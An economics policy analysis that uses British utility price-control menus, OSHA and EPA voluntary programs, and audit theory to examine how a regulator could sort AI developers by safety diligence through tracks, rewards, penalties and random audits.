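Ofgem accepted plans early from four distribution networks, all owned by one group. The networks received an upfront reward of 2.5% of their total spending and a 70% share of any savings. Ofgem applied the menu to the other five groups.

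| Company group | Forecast, with Ofgem's estimate as 100 | Result if it spends its forecast, £ millions | Result if it spends Ofgem's estimate, £ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity North West | 103.8 | −9.5 | +30.4 |
| SSE | 107.1 | −81.8 | +54.4 |
| Northern Powergrid | 109.9 | −115.2 | +43.1 |
| SP Energy Networks | 113.0 | −175.1 | +40.7 |
| UK Power Networks | 113.4 | −344.6 | +75.3 |

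The companies chose different points on the menu, but it is hard to say what their choices revealed. UK Power Networks may have been less efficient than Electricity North West or more inclined to exaggerate its costs, or Ofgem may have misjudged those costs. UK Power Networks blamed much of the gap on information that reached Ofgem after the company had submitted its plan, and on other disagreements about its efficient costs.

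Spending in the wider group of price controls that began in 2013 gives more reason to suspect that companies exaggerated their forecasts. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) compared companies' forecasts with what they expected to have spent by the end of the period. The forecasts were higher by 1% to 23%, depending on the sector. Ofgem accepted that part of the gap might have come from companies becoming more efficient, which the menu also paid them to do. A company that honestly forecasts 110 and then finds savings of 10 looks the same afterwards as one that forecasts 110 but expects to spend 100.

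It is even harder to tell whether the menu improved forecasts, because every company in a sector faced some version of the incentive, leaving no comparison group. The five groups cut their plans by a total of £743 million after Ofgem rejected the first versions. But they had also just lost the early reward and seen Ofgem's criticisms, so the cuts can't be attributed to the menu alone.

### Why Ofgem dropped the menu

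In *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), a consultation on the next round of price controls, Ofgem proposed removing the menu for gas networks and electricity transmission. Companies had consistently spent less than they forecast, and Ofgem doubted the assumptions behind the scheme.

The most important assumption was that a company couldn't influence Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 110. On the 2015 schedule, this costs it 0.25 if Ofgem's estimate stays at 100. But if the higher forecast leads Ofgem to raise its estimate to 100.5, the company ends up with about 1.76, compared with 1.7 for an honest forecast. Exaggerating becomes profitable once Ofgem raises its estimate by about four pence for every pound of exaggeration.

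Ofgem's estimates moved by much more than that when companies revised their plans together. The distributors told the Competition and Markets Authority that cutting £743 million from their plans had led Ofgem to lower its estimate of efficient spending by £625 million, or 84 pence for each pound cut. They offered this as evidence that their plans had helped consumers, but it also suggests that Ofgem's estimate depended heavily on what the companies submitted. A single company would have had less influence on the estimate, but it needed very little.

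A second assumption was that companies care only about average profit. Suppose a company is equally likely to spend 100 or 120. Forecasting 110 maximizes its average profit. Forecasting 120 instead lowers that average by about 0.25 but reduces the company's worst loss from 9.6 to 9.3. Ofgem thought cautious managers might accept such trades. It had also seen no evidence that companies paid staff for accurate forecasts, and it considered the scheme hard to explain inside a company. Ofgem's 2018 workshop slides show that some of this complexity was unnecessary, because it could have produced the same payoffs without mixing the company's forecast into the allowance.

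The final decision, also titled *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), confirmed the removal. Some companies had argued against it, saying that the idea was sound but that Ofgem should have published the schedule before they wrote their plans. Ofgem replied that publishing it earlier would not have made its estimates independent.

Under the replacement, the share of savings a company keeps depends on how well Ofgem can check its costs. The working plan was for companies to keep 50% of any savings on costs where Ofgem has good outside evidence, such as past spending or competitive bids, and 15% on other costs. A company with half its costs in each category would keep 32.5% of any savings overall. Ofgem also introduced a reward for good business plans and a penalty equal to 10% of any poorly justified costs it removed.

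An earlier draft of that reward would have penalized any forecast more than 4% above Ofgem's estimate. One company pointed out that a firm that already expected to exceed the threshold would lose nothing more by heavily inflating its forecast, and Ofgem dropped the threshold. An AI regulator would create the same problem if it treated all developers below some safety score the same way.

Ofgem has kept trying to get honest plans. Its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) has a chapter on "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives", and the economics consultancy Oxera (2025) describes the current business plan incentive as a reward for credible and efficient plans.

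Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, also used menus before moving to a different rule in 2019. According to the Ofgem slides, under the new rule a company that forecast 80% of Ofwat's estimate would keep 65% of any underspend and bear 50% of any overspend. One that forecast 120% would keep 35% and bear 65%. Whatever a company expected to spend, it did at least as well with the lower forecast, so all companies had a reason to make the same choice. A company might still hesitate to forecast low for fear that Ofwat would use the forecast to cut its allowance. The rule pushes forecasts down, which may be good for customers, but it doesn't reward accuracy.

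### Changing the schedule after companies had chosen

After the electricity distributors submitted their revised plans for 2015, Ofgem decided they had asked for too much to cover rising input prices and had underestimated the savings from smart grids. It cut their allowances by about £750 million. After this cut, all five groups would have received an upfront penalty under the original schedule, even those with the best plans. Ofgem therefore moved the break-even point, the forecast at which an accurate company earns no extra profit, from 100 to 102.9. This cost consumers about £290 million.

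British Gas Trading, which supplies energy to households and pays the networks' charges, appealed. It argued that the network companies had already written their plans, so a more generous schedule couldn't improve them, and that companies would expect similar leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies with better plans had been promised a reward, and that withholding it would discourage good plans in future.

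The Competition and Markets Authority agreed that the change couldn't affect plans already submitted, but it ruled that Ofgem was entitled to make some adjustment. Adding the same sum to every cell of the table leaves honesty as the best choice, but it changes how much companies earn, and such a surprise can affect whether they believe the regulator's next schedule. In this case, Ofgem had already changed its measure of efficiency, so it would have upset somebody's expectations whichever schedule it used.

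### How much two options can capture

The British schedule had a different combination of terms for every forecast, but a simpler menu might have worked almost as well. Rogerson's three-quarters result (2003) concerns a buyer that lets a supplier choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement. Chu and Sappington's model shows where the fraction comes from.

Suppose a supplier's cost without effort is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 140, and only the supplier knows it. Effort can reduce the cost, but each further reduction is harder, and the most the supplier can gain, after subtracting the burden of the effort, is 10. The buyer offers a choice between a fixed price of 100 and reimbursement. A supplier whose cost would have been 110 can just break even at the fixed price by working hard, so suppliers between 100 and 110 accept it. The rest choose reimbursement and make no effort.

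A quarter of suppliers take the fixed price, and the buyer saves an average of 5 on each, so its expected saving is 1.25. The best possible menu would require slightly less effort from each successively less efficient supplier and would save the buyer 1.67. The two-option menu therefore achieves 75% of the largest possible saving. That share would be higher if effort could save more relative to the range of costs.

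The result depends on costs being evenly spread and effort getting steadily harder. With evenly spread costs, Chu and Sappington find that the buyer can raise the fraction to almost 90% by replacing the fixed price with an option that reimburses part of the cost.

Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, supports simple menus for buyers who want to limit the worst case. He proves that no alternative scheme costs the buyer the same or less for every possible type of supplier and strictly less for some. Other economists doubt that offering even two options is worthwhile. Brown and Sappington (2018), in *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, find that letting an electricity utility choose between cost-sharing rules typically gains very little over one well-chosen rule. Escobar and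 Pulgar (2016) note that menus are rare in practice. Their explanation is that a menu gives a firm with both a hidden type and a hidden action, such as an AI developer, new ways to choose one option and then behave as if it had chosen another. A single contract with a fixed payment and a bonus can then be better.

### Fewer inspections for safer workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace with a good safety system can apply to join. Before admitting a site, OSHA compares its injury rates with its industry's average and sends a team to inspect it and interview workers. Members are exempt from routine planned inspections, but OSHA still investigates deaths and complaints. Membership grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

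OSHA reports that members have about half their industries' average rate of injuries serious enough to keep people from their normal work. This is some evidence that safer workplaces joined, but OSHA had selected them partly for low injury rates. Luck can also produce a gap. Suppose many identical workplaces each have 100 workers and an average of 4 injuries a year. In any one year, about 43% of them will have 3 or fewer. If OSHA admitted those, its members would have averaged 2.2 injuries that year, 45% below the norm, but would average 4 again the next year. If OSHA judged sites by three years of records, luck alone would still create a gap of about 25%.

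OSHA would have had to follow members and similar non-members over time to find out whether membership made workplaces safer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in 2009 that OSHA had not adequately evaluated the program. OSHA had commissioned a study, but its design was flawed and too few members responded. OSHA also checked applicants more carefully than existing members, and the auditors found that some sites had stayed in the program after serious safety deficiencies contributed to deaths there.

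### The EPA's Performance Track

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar scheme, the National Environmental Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. To join, facilities needed an environmental management system and a good record of obeying the law, and they had to promise further improvements. Members received public recognition, some flexibility over rules and a low priority for routine inspections. The scheme had about 550 members near the end.

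The EPA checked applicants less rigorously than OSHA did, relying mostly on applications and compliance records and visiting only some members. In 2007 the agency's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had made all the improvements they promised. Most had better compliance records and lower toxic releases than was usual in their sectors, but some did worse, so membership was an unreliable sign of quality.

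Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the program for several years, surveying both members and non-members, and doubted the EPA's claim that it had attracted the top performers. Members differed from non-members mainly in their eagerness to engage with government and local communities. The rewards may have been better suited to attracting such firms than to attracting clean ones, because recognition is worth most to a company that cares about public relations. The EPA closed the program in 2009.

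Joining may have had an effect even on facilities that missed some of their goals, since a facility that achieves two of four ambitious goals may have improved more than one that promised nothing. The EPA couldn't tell because it had no good comparison group.

### Firms that report their own violations

Since 1995 the EPA has also offered lower penalties to companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. If a company finds the violation through a regular audit, the EPA can waive the punitive part of the fine, though it may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule.

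Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found in 2004 that early disclosures were mostly of minor violations, such as missing paperwork. Companies have little reason to disclose problems that are expensive to fix if they are unlikely to be caught. Suppose the fine is 100, the chance of detection is 10%, and a company that is caught must pay the fine and fix the problem. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if the repair costs less than about 11. If the chance of detection rises to 30%, the limit rises to about 43. Lower penalties for disclosure work best when companies already expect inspectors to find serious problems.

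Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. In 2011 they reported that facilities which disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The EPA also inspected these facilities less often, and the results suggest that this was justified. Among the voluntary schemes, this is the best evidence that a regulator can use a firm's own choice to decide where to inspect less often. It is weaker evidence that disclosure caused the improvement, since a company may disclose old violations because new managers have already decided to improve compliance.

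Self-reported results also need checking. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) reviews research on schemes that require factories to publish their pollution. Reported emissions under the American scheme fell by more than 45% in two decades, but up to a third of facilities broke the reporting rules in a given year. Canadian companies facing consumer pressure cut visible releases, such as air pollution, but increased less visible ones underground. A developer that publishes scores on a few safety tests might similarly neglect whatever those tests don't cover.

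Oestreich also explains how a regulator can use past audits to allocate future ones. In Ontario, inspectors could visit about 5,000 of 125,000 facilities a year, or 4%. If honest reporting costs a facility $10,000 and the fine for a false report is $100,000, a 4% chance of inspection does not deter false reports. If the regulator instead inspects 2.4% of most facilities but 12% of those it has caught before, and lets them return to the first group after a clean inspection, facilities in the second group report honestly. The total number of inspections stays about the same, but one facility in six now reports honestly. OSHA and the EPA reduced inspections for firms with good records, and this calculation suggests that regulators get the most from the saved inspections by moving them to firms with bad records.

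### What AI regulators would have to work with

The British menu could reward accurate forecasts because every company's actual spending eventually appeared in its accounts. No such figure exists for safety effort, but some narrower quantities can be measured. For example, a regulator could ask a developer to forecast what share of attacks by an outside team will get past its safeguards, then measure the actual share. A schedule like Ofgem's could make an honest forecast the developer's best choice. The developer must not control the team that does the measuring, and the forecast would show only how well the developer knows its own system, which is one part of safety effort.

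The regulator would also need its own estimate of what good safety work looks like, and it would find it harder than Ofgem did to keep that estimate independent. Ofgem could compare 14 electricity distribution networks that did much the same job, with decades of records. Frontier AI developers are fewer, and their systems change within months. Much of the expertise is inside the companies, so each would have a large influence on any benchmark.

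Entry checks are easier for an AI regulator to copy. OSHA's site visits are closer to a deep audit than the EPA's application reviews, and the regulator can repeat them. Both programs suggest that the regulator should set rules for removing members before admitting any.

The small number of developers would make it especially hard to learn whether an audited track works. Suppose 8 developers join one and none causes a serious harm in five years. In the running example, that would happen about 13% of the time even if none of them made any effort. In a program with 2,000 workplaces, there are enough injuries each year to give a much clearer answer.

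A regulator could learn faster from outcomes that occur often, such as whether promised tests took place and how many faults an outside team found. If more developers qualified than it could audit, it could also admit some by lottery and compare them with the rest, much as the researchers in Gujarat did with factories. With ten developers, the regulator could detect only large effects, but it would at least know that the developers it admitted hadn't selected themselves.

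## How a menu stops separating developers, and how to tell

A menu can separate developers in its first year and stop doing so later, even if nobody changes the written rules. In a version of the running example that works, the reward for joining the audited track is 30, failing an audit costs 200, and the regulator audits each developer on the track with a probability of 18.75% a year. The diligent developer joins, makes the effort and gains about 8 a year, while the lax one stays on the standard track.

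### When auditing seems pointless

If this menu works, every developer on the audited track makes the effort, so an audit there can only fail a developer by mistake. A regulator with a tight budget will eventually question spending $1 million on each audit to confirm what it already knows. But if it stops auditing, a developer on the track gains 30 without the effort and only 10 with it, so the diligent developers stop making the effort and the lax ones join the track.

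Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, describes a general weakness of audit schemes. Once the agent's choice of contract reveals information, a costly audit is no longer in the principal's interest. A promise of random audits is also hard to enforce, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the auditors are trying.

*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) works out the best contract for a principal who can't make a binding promise to audit. The contract has to give the principal a reason to audit and the agent a reason to comply. The principal has to tolerate some cheating, and audits more often than one who could make that promise. In Khalil's earlier dissertation, *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991), the chance of an audit is a best reply to the chance that the agent misreports, so the principal audits because the agent may have misreported.

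A similar balance can arise on the AI menu. Suppose an audit costs the regulator 1, and catching a lax developer, meaning one that made no effort, is worth 5 to it. Since an audit catches a lax developer 80% of the time, auditing is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of the developers on the track are lax. With 8 diligent developers there, the regulator has no reason to audit until three lax ones have joined. If catching a lax developer is worth 50, auditing is worthwhile once one developer in forty is lax, so the track ends up with fewer lax developers when the regulator values catching them more.

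Letting the agency keep the fines would create the opposite problem, too much auditing. Auditing a diligent developer would cost the agency 1 and bring in an average of 10 in fines from audits that wrongly fail the developer, so the agency would want to audit everyone every year. Annual audits would use up the diligent developer's whole profit from joining.

A run of clean audits can come from a working menu or from a regulator that has stopped trying. The number of completed audits is a better sign, but it takes longer to reveal a problem when there are few developers. With five developers on the track, an honest regulator has a 35% chance of doing no audits in a given year, a 13% chance of doing none in two years, and a 4% chance of doing none in three. An outsider would therefore have to wait about three years before the absence of audits became strong evidence that the regulator had broken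 its promise.

The regulator can fix this by announcing a number of audits instead of a probability. Suppose it draws one of the five developers by public lottery at the end of each year and examines that year's records. Each developer then faces a 20% chance of an audit, slightly more than the menu requires, and anyone can see whether the audit took place. All five must be in the draw every year, because otherwise the one just audited would know it was safe from the next audit. Audits on request also avoid the problem.

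Another fix is to give the decision to someone else. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government that can't commit to an income tax audit policy can do as well as if it could, by delegating the policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based only on publicly observable totals. A government that keeps control and commits itself to the same totals does worse. For AI, the manager could run a separate audit office whose budget depended on completing audits, not on finding failures. The office might then do quick, shallow audits, so someone would still need to test it with planted faults.

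In Pollrich's own solution, the agent reports to a mediator, who draws a contract at random with odds that depend on the report. The regulator sees the contract but not the report, so it stays uncertain enough to have a reason to audit. Pollrich finds that offering a menu alone is generally not the best scheme when the regulator can't commit to audits. An AI version would be hard to defend in public, since two developers that gave the same report could end up with different obligations. The public lottery seems more practical, at least while there are few enough developers for people to follow each audit.

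### When joining leads to tougher terms

A regulator can also misuse what it learns. By joining the audited track, a developer reveals that safety effort is fairly cheap for it. The regulator may then decide that the developer doesn't need such a generous reward. A developer that expects this may hide its ability.

Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in central planning, where a factory that does well gets a more demanding target next time and so holds back. In its model, the planner may have to pay more for output than would otherwise be best to get factories to show what they can do. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

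Laffont and Tirole prove that if firms' abilities vary continuously and the regulator can't commit for more than one period, no first-period scheme fully separates them. A firm that reveals its ability earns no extra profit afterwards. If it instead imitates a slightly less able firm, it loses almost nothing now and keeps some profit later. Under the British electricity menu, for example, a company that exaggerated its forecast by 5 points lost only about 0.06. It would have gained overall if the exaggeration had made its next allowance even one point more generous.

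The ratchet is weaker with only two types and two tracks, provided that a developer can always return to the same standard track as everyone else. The regulator can then take away the diligent developer's gain of 8 in later years, but can't leave it worse off than if it had never joined unless it had to spend money in advance. Suppose the developer first has to spend 15 on safety staff and tools. Two years on the original terms would bring in 16, just enough to recover the cost. But if it expects the regulator to cut the reward from 30 to 22 after a year, it expects to lose about 7 and doesn't join.

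If the regulator offered 7 more in the first year to make up for this, the reward would be 37, and a lax developer could join, make no effort, gain an average of 7 and return to the standard track before the terms changed. Armstrong and Sappington describe the same danger in utility regulation, where Laffont and Tirole call it the "take the money and run" strategy. To prevent it, the regulator would have to raise the first-year audit rate to 23%.

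Leniency can also stop a menu from separating developers. Suppose again that 15 of the standard track's 40 units of obligations do very little good. Once the lax developer has chosen that track, both it and the regulator would benefit from dropping them. But the reward for joining the audited track would then fall from 30 to 15, too little to make up for the diligent developer's effort. Armstrong and Sappington point out that this problem is hard to overcome because both parties agree to the change. A law that only protects developers against harsher terms would not prevent such a change.

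Hiding is difficult to see directly. One symptom is that applications drop after each revision of the terms. Another is that a group of developers promise exactly the minimum, although their published work suggests they could do more. A regulator can also ask developers why they left the track, preferably through someone who doesn't set the terms.

The obvious solution is to fix the terms for several years. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that can commit itself offers the same scheme in both periods and ignores what it learned in the first. They doubt that governments can usually do this, since one administration can't bind the next. AI also changes so quickly that a five-year-old list of tests might be useless. A compromise would be to fix the reward and the penalty but let technical experts update the tests. The audit body could also keep the detailed files and tell the regulator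 only whether each developer passed. Armstrong and Sappington note that society can be better off when a regulator that can't commit itself has less information.

Some developers may want tougher rules, however. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights reduce their commercial advantage. If the standard track's cost rises from 40 to 50, a lax developer on that track bears the increase, while a diligent rival on the audited track loses nothing. The diligent developer may therefore be happy to show how much safety work is possible, as long as the new demands fall on others. But the change also raises the reward for joining the audited track to 40, so the lax developer will join without making the effort unless the regulator raises the audit rate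 to 25%.

### When developers underestimate the danger

So far both developers have known the true chance of a serious harm. Suppose they instead think every harm is only a third as likely as it really is. They then make the same choices as if they could pay only a third of the damages, so both choose the liability track and make no effort.

A regulator can check a company's bank balance but not what its managers believe. Even a developer with unlimited money would make this choice.

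Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) analyse this problem in a model of one AI developer and a population of possible users. The developer can release its system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group. The system may harm people who don't use it, and the developer expects less harm than society does. Both sides hold their views honestly, and neither knows how much harm the system will cause.

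A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs would lead to the best decisions if everyone had the same beliefs about the harm. An optimistic developer expects a small tax bill, so it releases too much too soon. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm and adjusted for the developer's beliefs. But it would have to ask the developer for those beliefs, and since more optimistic developers would pay more, they would all claim to be worried.

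Some invented numbers show why a trial works better. Suppose a full release brings benefits of 100 a year and causes harm of either 40 or 200, which society considers equally likely. The average harm is 120, so society would lose 20 in the first year from an immediate full release, but only 1 from a trial with 5% of users. If the trial reveals which case is true, the regulator can allow a full release when the harm is 40, for a gain of 60 a year, and withdraw the system when it is 200. A developer that puts the chance of the worse case at only a quarter expects harm of 80, so it would release the system fully at once even if it had to pay for all the harm.

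Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a two-stage rule gives the best outcome in their model without any need to know the developer's beliefs:

1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of users for a trial.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to allow a full release or require withdrawal.

The regulator has to set the size of the trial because the developer would make it too big. The rule still works when the developer can't pay for all the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted controlled trials of this kind since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as an example of what their model predicts. They add that liability works better when developers know much more than the regulator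 and the two sides mostly agree about the risks.

The two-stage rule replaces screening, since its trial produces new information about the system and isn't meant to reveal the developer's type. Fryer suggests a provisional track that looks similar, but it depends on whether the firm is new rather than on how uncertain the harm is. An experienced developer with a new kind of system may know as little about its dangers as a newcomer does, so the two-stage rule seems better suited to frontier AI.

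The trial also has to produce useful evidence. In the running example, a developer that makes no effort has a 5% chance a year of causing serious harm. If the risk is proportional to use, a three-month trial with 5% of users has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of causing such harm, so the regulator would have to look for warning signs instead, such as users getting past safeguards. If a developer publishes its model weights, nobody can withdraw them. For a release that can't be undone, the rule of Guerreiro and colleagues reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid it.

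The audited track is less sensitive to optimism about harm, because the penalty depends on whether the developer did the promised work. But a lax developer may still be too optimistic about the audit. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of passing without effort, it expects a penalty of only 15 a year, so it joins for the reward of 30. The sign of this mistake is a developer that fails the audit and seems surprised. On the liability track, a regulator could ask each developer to forecast how many minor incidents its systems will cause, then compare the forecast with the actual number. A developer whose incidents regularly exceed its forecasts is probably underestimating serious harms too.

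### When early release is worth more than any fine

The reward in the example is modest because it consists only of lighter obligations. Suppose those obligations also let a developer release its main model a month earlier each year, and that month is worth 300 in a race with other developers. The reward is then 330. With a penalty of 200, even auditing every year deters lax developers only if the reward is at most 160. At an audit rate of 18.75%, the penalty would have to be 2,200 to deter them.

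A race also makes safety effort more expensive, because that effort includes delaying a launch to investigate problems. If the delay costs each developer 150, effort costs the diligent one 170 and the lax one 210. The cheapest menu that attracts the diligent developer then needs an expected penalty of 227 before allowing for the audit's accuracy, but the regulator could impose only 200, even by auditing every year.

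Delay may also make effort more costly for the diligent developer than for the lax one. Suppose the diligent developer is leading the race and loses 150 by waiting, while the lax one is behind and loses only 50. Including these losses, effort costs the diligent developer 170 and the lax one 110. A reward large enough to attract the diligent developer will also attract the lax one, and a smaller reward may attract only the lax one.

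The clearest sign is that lax developers join, fail audits, pay the fine and apply again. A regulator might also notice that developers care much more about when approvals come than about how many reports they have to write.

A delay would work better as a penalty than a fixed fine because it hurts developers more when speed is worth more to them. If the audited track gives a developer a month's lead, a failed audit should delay its next release by nearly seven months at an audit rate of 18.75%, or by two and a half months at 50%. These figures hold whether a month is worth 30 or 3,000, provided a developer loses as much from each month of delay as it gains from a month's lead. The fine of 200 still offsets the rest of the reward. A seven-month delay could ruin a startup that failed by mistake, so the higher audit rate is probably worth the expense. The regulator would also need the legal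 power to delay releases after a failed audit, which the FRONTIER Act gives only for models that present an imminent catastrophic risk.

Leaving speed out of the reward would be simpler. The regulator could apply the same release procedure on both tracks and offer only public contracts or fewer required reports. This doesn't make effort less burdensome for a developer that is racing, but it keeps the reward within the range of ordinary fines.

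Developers could also agree to race less. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development and put safety ahead of growth, all within nine hours of one another. Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. An endorsement alone doesn't change the numbers in the example. An actual slowdown would help the menu separate developers only if it reduced what a developer gains by being first. If everyone takes twice as long but a month's lead is still worth 300, a lax developer has the same reason to cheat.

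### When developers differ in more than diligence

The example has sorted developers by a single hidden trait, the cost of safety effort. Developers may also differ in how much they value the reward. A large company with many products could save far more from lighter obligations than a small one. Suppose the reward is worth 30 to two of four developers and 90 to the other two, and the penalty is 200 for all four.

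| Developer | Value of the reward | Choice at an audit rate of 18.75% | Choice at an audit rate of 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, diligent | 30 | Audited track, with effort | Audited track, with effort |
| Large, diligent | 90 | Audited track, with effort | Audited track, with effort |
| Small, lax | 30 | Standard track | Standard track |
| Large, lax | 90 | Audited track, no effort | Audited track, with effort |

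At the lower audit rate, the large lax developer expects a penalty of 30 and collects a reward worth 90. At the higher rate, it still joins but now makes the effort, because it gains 25.5 that way and only 18 by cheating. The regulator gets effort from every developer on the track, but can no longer infer from a developer's joining that effort costs it little. Whether this justifies more than doubling the audits depends, as before, on how much harm the effort prevents.

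Size is easy to observe, so the regulator can also set the penalty in proportion to it. If large developers lose 600 for failing an audit, the large lax developer gains nothing by cheating, even at the lower audit rate, because its expected penalty equals the reward of 90.

The large lax developer still gains about 24 by joining and making the effort, so it does that instead of taking the standard track. The bigger penalty stops it from cheating but doesn't separate it from the diligent developers. To separate them, the regulator would also have to make the reward worth less to large companies, for example by capping the relief any developer can get.

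Other traits are harder to observe, such as how much a company fears bad publicity or how confident it is of winning a dispute with the regulator. Diligence itself may have several parts, since a developer can find testing cheap and security expensive. Armstrong and Sappington analyse a similar case, in which a utility makes two products and each may be cheap or expensive to produce. The best scheme depends on how strongly the two costs are correlated.

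To apply their result to AI, a regulator would compare developers that find testing cheap with those that find it expensive. If the first group is at least twice as likely to find security cheap too, say 80% against 30%, the regulator can write separate menus for testing and security. If it is less than twice as likely, say 80% against 50%, the regulator does better to link the menus, so that the terms for security depend on what the developer chose for testing. The harshest terms then go to developers that claim to find both expensive. Few really do, and the harsh terms discourage the more common developers, which find only one expensive, from claiming that both are.

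A regulator can suspect this kind of failure when developers on the audited track are more alike in size or business model than in their audit results. Choosing the standard track is also weak evidence of laxity, because a diligent developer that values the reward at only 10 will stay there. Punishing it for that choice would be a mistake.

### Comparing audits on both tracks

The most direct way to test whether a menu still separates developers is to run the same deep audit on randomly chosen developers from both tracks. Auditing the standard track doesn't deter cheating, because nobody gains by falsely choosing it, but it lets the regulator compare safety effort across the two tracks. Developers on the standard track never promised safety effort, so the regulator shouldn't penalize them for making none. It would have to require them to agree to occasional audits as a condition of using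 the track.

Suppose the regulator audits one developer from each track. The table shows how likely each pair of results is in three situations, using the usual error rates.

| Situation | Only the audited-track developer passes | Both pass | Both fail | Only the standard-track developer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on the audited track only | 76% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| No effort on either track | 16% | 4% | 64% | 16% |
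| Effort on both tracks | 5% | 90% | 0.3% | 5% |

If both developers fail, the audited track is probably rewarding developers for promises they don't keep. If both pass, developers are probably making the effort regardless of the reward, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want to keep their customers. The reward then adds little safety, which auditors would never discover by checking only the audited track.

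The comparison detects only effort, so it can't tell a diligent developer hiding on the standard track from a lax one. In the running example, the diligent developer makes no effort there and fails the audit just as a lax one would. To find such developers, the regulator could improve the offer for a year and see which ones join. At a reward of 35 and an audit rate of 22%, a developer that joins for the first time and does the work probably has an effort cost between 28 and 33. The temporary offer won't draw out developers that are hiding because they expect the terms to get worse later.

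### What a handful of developers can show

A regulator can learn a fair amount about a developer from an audit. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer on the audited track is making the effort. A developer that makes the effort passes 95% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 20% of the time. One clean audit raises the probability to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%. A failed first audit would instead lower it from 50% to 6%. If the regulator started out 90% confident, a failure would still leave a 36% chance that the developer had made the effort, so the regulator would have good reason to repeat the audit before imposing a large penalty.

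These figures depend on the audit's accuracy. If developers have learned to evade audits, so that a developer making no effort passes 70% of the time, a clean audit raises the probability that a developer is making an effort only from 50% to 58%.

Random audits also take a long time to produce this evidence. If each developer has an 18.75% chance of being audited each year, it waits more than five years on average for its first audit and almost eleven for its second. It has a 54% chance of not being audited in the first three years. By the time the regulator has two clean audits, the developer may have replaced its models, managers and most of its safety staff.

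With five developers on the track, the regulator can expect about one audit a year. How much it can learn from each audit depends on whether the developers behave alike. If either all five are making the effort or none is, two clean audits of different developers raise the probability that all five are making it to 96%. If each decides independently, the same audits raise the probability to 83% for each of the two developers audited and don't change it for the other three. The regulator can't assume the five behave alike, since the menu exists because developers differ.

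When only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, the regulator should audit all of them once near the start instead of waiting for a random sample to build up. Auditing five would cost about $5 million. The chance that at least four pass is 98% if all five are making the effort and below 1% if none is. The regulator would learn in one year what would take more than five years with random audits, though it would still be only fairly confident about any single developer. For another $3 million, it could audit three developers on the standard track as a comparison.

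The regulator must keep auditing even after a good result in the first year. A lax developer that knew about the early audit could make the effort for one year, at an expected loss of 40. If audits then ended, it would gain 30 a year by making no effort, which would more than cover the loss in two years. Continuing to audit at 18.75% removes that gain.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* shows more generally that standard statistical methods fail when the people under study can change their behavior to influence the estimates, as developers could here. Its solution is to adjust audits as evidence comes in and to let participants flag estimates they believe are wrong. The number of audits then grows very slowly with the number of decisions but quickly with the number of participants. This saves many audits over thousands of decisions, but probably very few over ten yearly reviews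 of five companies.

The regulator can check more decisions by looking at individual promises, such as whether a developer ran a particular test before a particular release. A developer that has six releases a year and promises ten tests for each makes 60 such promises a year. If it skipped a tenth of the tests, a random check of 20 would find at least one skipped test about 90% of the time. The checks would show whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but not whether the tests were any good.
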